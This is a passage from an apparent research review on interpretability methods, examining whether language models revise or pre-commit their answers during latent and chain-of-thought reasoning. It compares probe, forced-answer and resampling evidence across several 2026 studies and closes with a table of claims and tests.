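|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 80.7 |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 80.2 |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 42.2 |
| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 57.1 |

These models depended on their latent thoughts, and their readouts gave substantial probability to both the correct next item and wrong neighbours at the same time. When the top answer changes in such a state, the model may be choosing between candidates that were still open, as in the Sokoban level with two equally good routes, rather than retracting an answer it held.

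Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped Coconut and the similar model CODI after each of their six latent thoughts. They recorded when the answer first matched the final one and when it stopped changing. On two logic datasets, the models rarely needed any latent thoughts to reach a stable answer, but on arithmetic they needed some. Comparing the two points gives a simple behavioural test for reversals. If the answer first matches after two thoughts but is stable only after four, the model must have given a different answer after the third.

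Neither study included Huginn, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues list looped models as future work, so the critique doesn't refute Cui and Ye. But it is a reason to measure how Huginn's accuracy changes from one step to the next. If accuracy stopped rising before most of the reversals occurred, those reversals could hardly have improved the answers.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

If a model settles on its answer before it writes any reasoning, few changes of mind can follow. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether models do this, using five models and four sets of two-choice questions. They read the model's state at the last token of the prompt. Their probe is the difference between the average state before a "yes" answer and the average state before a "no" answer, and it scores a new state by how closely that state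 points in the same direction.

On questions about anachronisms and social norms, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model. It was 0.81 to 0.96 for sports questions and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

A very high AUROC means that the model can rarely have changed its answer later, unless the probe has learned to predict such changes. A low AUROC could mean that the model held an answer and dropped it, or that it didn't have one yet. Forcing an answer at the same point would help to distinguish these cases. Sarfati and colleagues found a 67% match between immediate and reasoned forecasts, which fell to 56% on questions from early 2026. Some of the mismatches could be retractions, and others could be weak first guesses.

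Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, at most 20% of answers changed. When they substituted faulty reasoning that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, although the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly. A probe can therefore accurately decode an early answer that later reasoning can still easily change.

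To test whether the decoded direction affects the answer, researchers added it to the model's activations during the reasoning. This flipped more answers than edits of equal size in unrelated directions. The unrelated edits also flipped many answers, and their flip rates levelled off near 50%, as random guessing would produce once an edit has disrupted the model's reasoning.

### Newer evidence for revised answers

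More recent studies depend less on fitted probes because they use forced answers or repeated continuations. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning in three models. They counted a guess only if the model's confidence was more than halfway from its confidence without reasoning to its confidence at the end. This threshold excludes many of the narrow leads that Cui and Ye's definition allows.

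In many runs of GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the model held one or more such guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, and later replaced them. When the model solved the same problem several times, the sets of replaced guesses overlapped strongly (the median share in common was 0.71). The guesses also appeared at more consistent points in the reasoning than when the researchers shuffled positions between problems. Random fluctuation is unlikely to produce these patterns.

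But some of the guesses may be intermediate results rather than predictions of the final answer. If a solution finds x = 5 before calculating 2x + 1, a model forced to answer at that point may output 5. Such intermediate results would also recur at similar points in every run. Checking whether the replaced guesses appear in the text as intermediate results would help rule this out.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 5.2% of the detected mismatches between a model's internal answer and its text as "silent error correction". This category covers periods of disagreement that end in agreement. But the paper's internal measure tracks only the probability of the correct answer. If that probability is high for ten steps before the model writes the answer, the disagreement also ends in agreement, even though the model has not corrected an error.

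Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, let a model continue many times from the same point in its reasoning and recorded how often each answer resulted. They counted how often the leading answer changed and how often an earlier leader returned. Apart from sampling error, the answer frequencies are the model's true chances of ending on each answer, so they form a martingale if the original reasoning was sampled in the same way. A change of leader is therefore a change in the forecast of the final answer, and the model might have given a different answer if stopped at that point. Some counted changes can also be sampling errors, since going from a tie between B and C to a lead for B counts as a switch.

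### An agent that keeps switching

The case most similar to Sokoban is a language model that moves through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) forced GPT-OSS 20B to choose a direction at many points in its reasoning before each move. On average, its choice changed six times before settling. The chance of a change from one point to the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

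Unlike Cui and Ye, they also measured how easily an irrelevant change can reverse the choice. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time. That rate can't simply be subtracted from 13.3%, because they chose the test points to cover all levels of confidence. But it suggests that many early switches reflected wavering between weak preferences.

The switches seldom followed a corrected mistake about the grid. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its situation before and after 682 changes of move, and at least one answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 cases. The model went from a best move to a worse one in 161 of the changes.

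Changing the text affected the choice much more than editing the activations did. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model gave 60–67% of the probability to the move from that reasoning and 13–17% to the original move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state of the last 12 tokens worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Much of the decision therefore seems to depend on the written reasoning, so a probe's answer may flip because the text has changed. Changed text caused most of the changed verdicts in Khatri's repeated runs. The text and activation experiments concern only the next move, so they don't show whether the model held or dropped a longer route to the goal.

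### Claims and tests

| Claim | Tests passed | Tests failed | Tests not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn drops one answer for another (Cui and Ye) | Stopping the model at each step; three-step persistence rule | None | Minimum margin; chance-reversal baseline; repeated random starts |
| Huginn's reversals improve its answers (Cui and Ye) | None that separates cause from selection | None | Accuracy before and after reversal in the same cases |
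| Inflections are more common in less confident responses (Boppana and colleagues) | Comparison of rates in two models | "Almost exclusively", given rates of 0.020 and 0.045 | Comparison at equal difficulty |
| An inflection marks a change of answer at that moment (Boppana and colleagues) | None consistently | Timing test, which varied with model, questions and settings | Joint flips of probe and forced answer |
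| Fine-tuned Coconut models need latent thoughts for the category task (tested by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | None | Removal of the latent thoughts | The same removal test in looped models |
| Models often fix their answer before reasoning (Cox and colleagues) | Removal of reasoning in most cases; steering compared with unrelated directions | Strong early decoding on logical deduction | Forced answers throughout the reasoning |
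| Models revise confident guesses (Scalena and colleagues) | Forced answers; confidence threshold; recurrence across runs | None | Check for intermediate results |
| An agent's preferred move changes before it settles (Okcu and colleagues) | Forced choices; control of the choice through text | Control through targeted activation edits | Neutral-sentence baseline matched to the observed switches |
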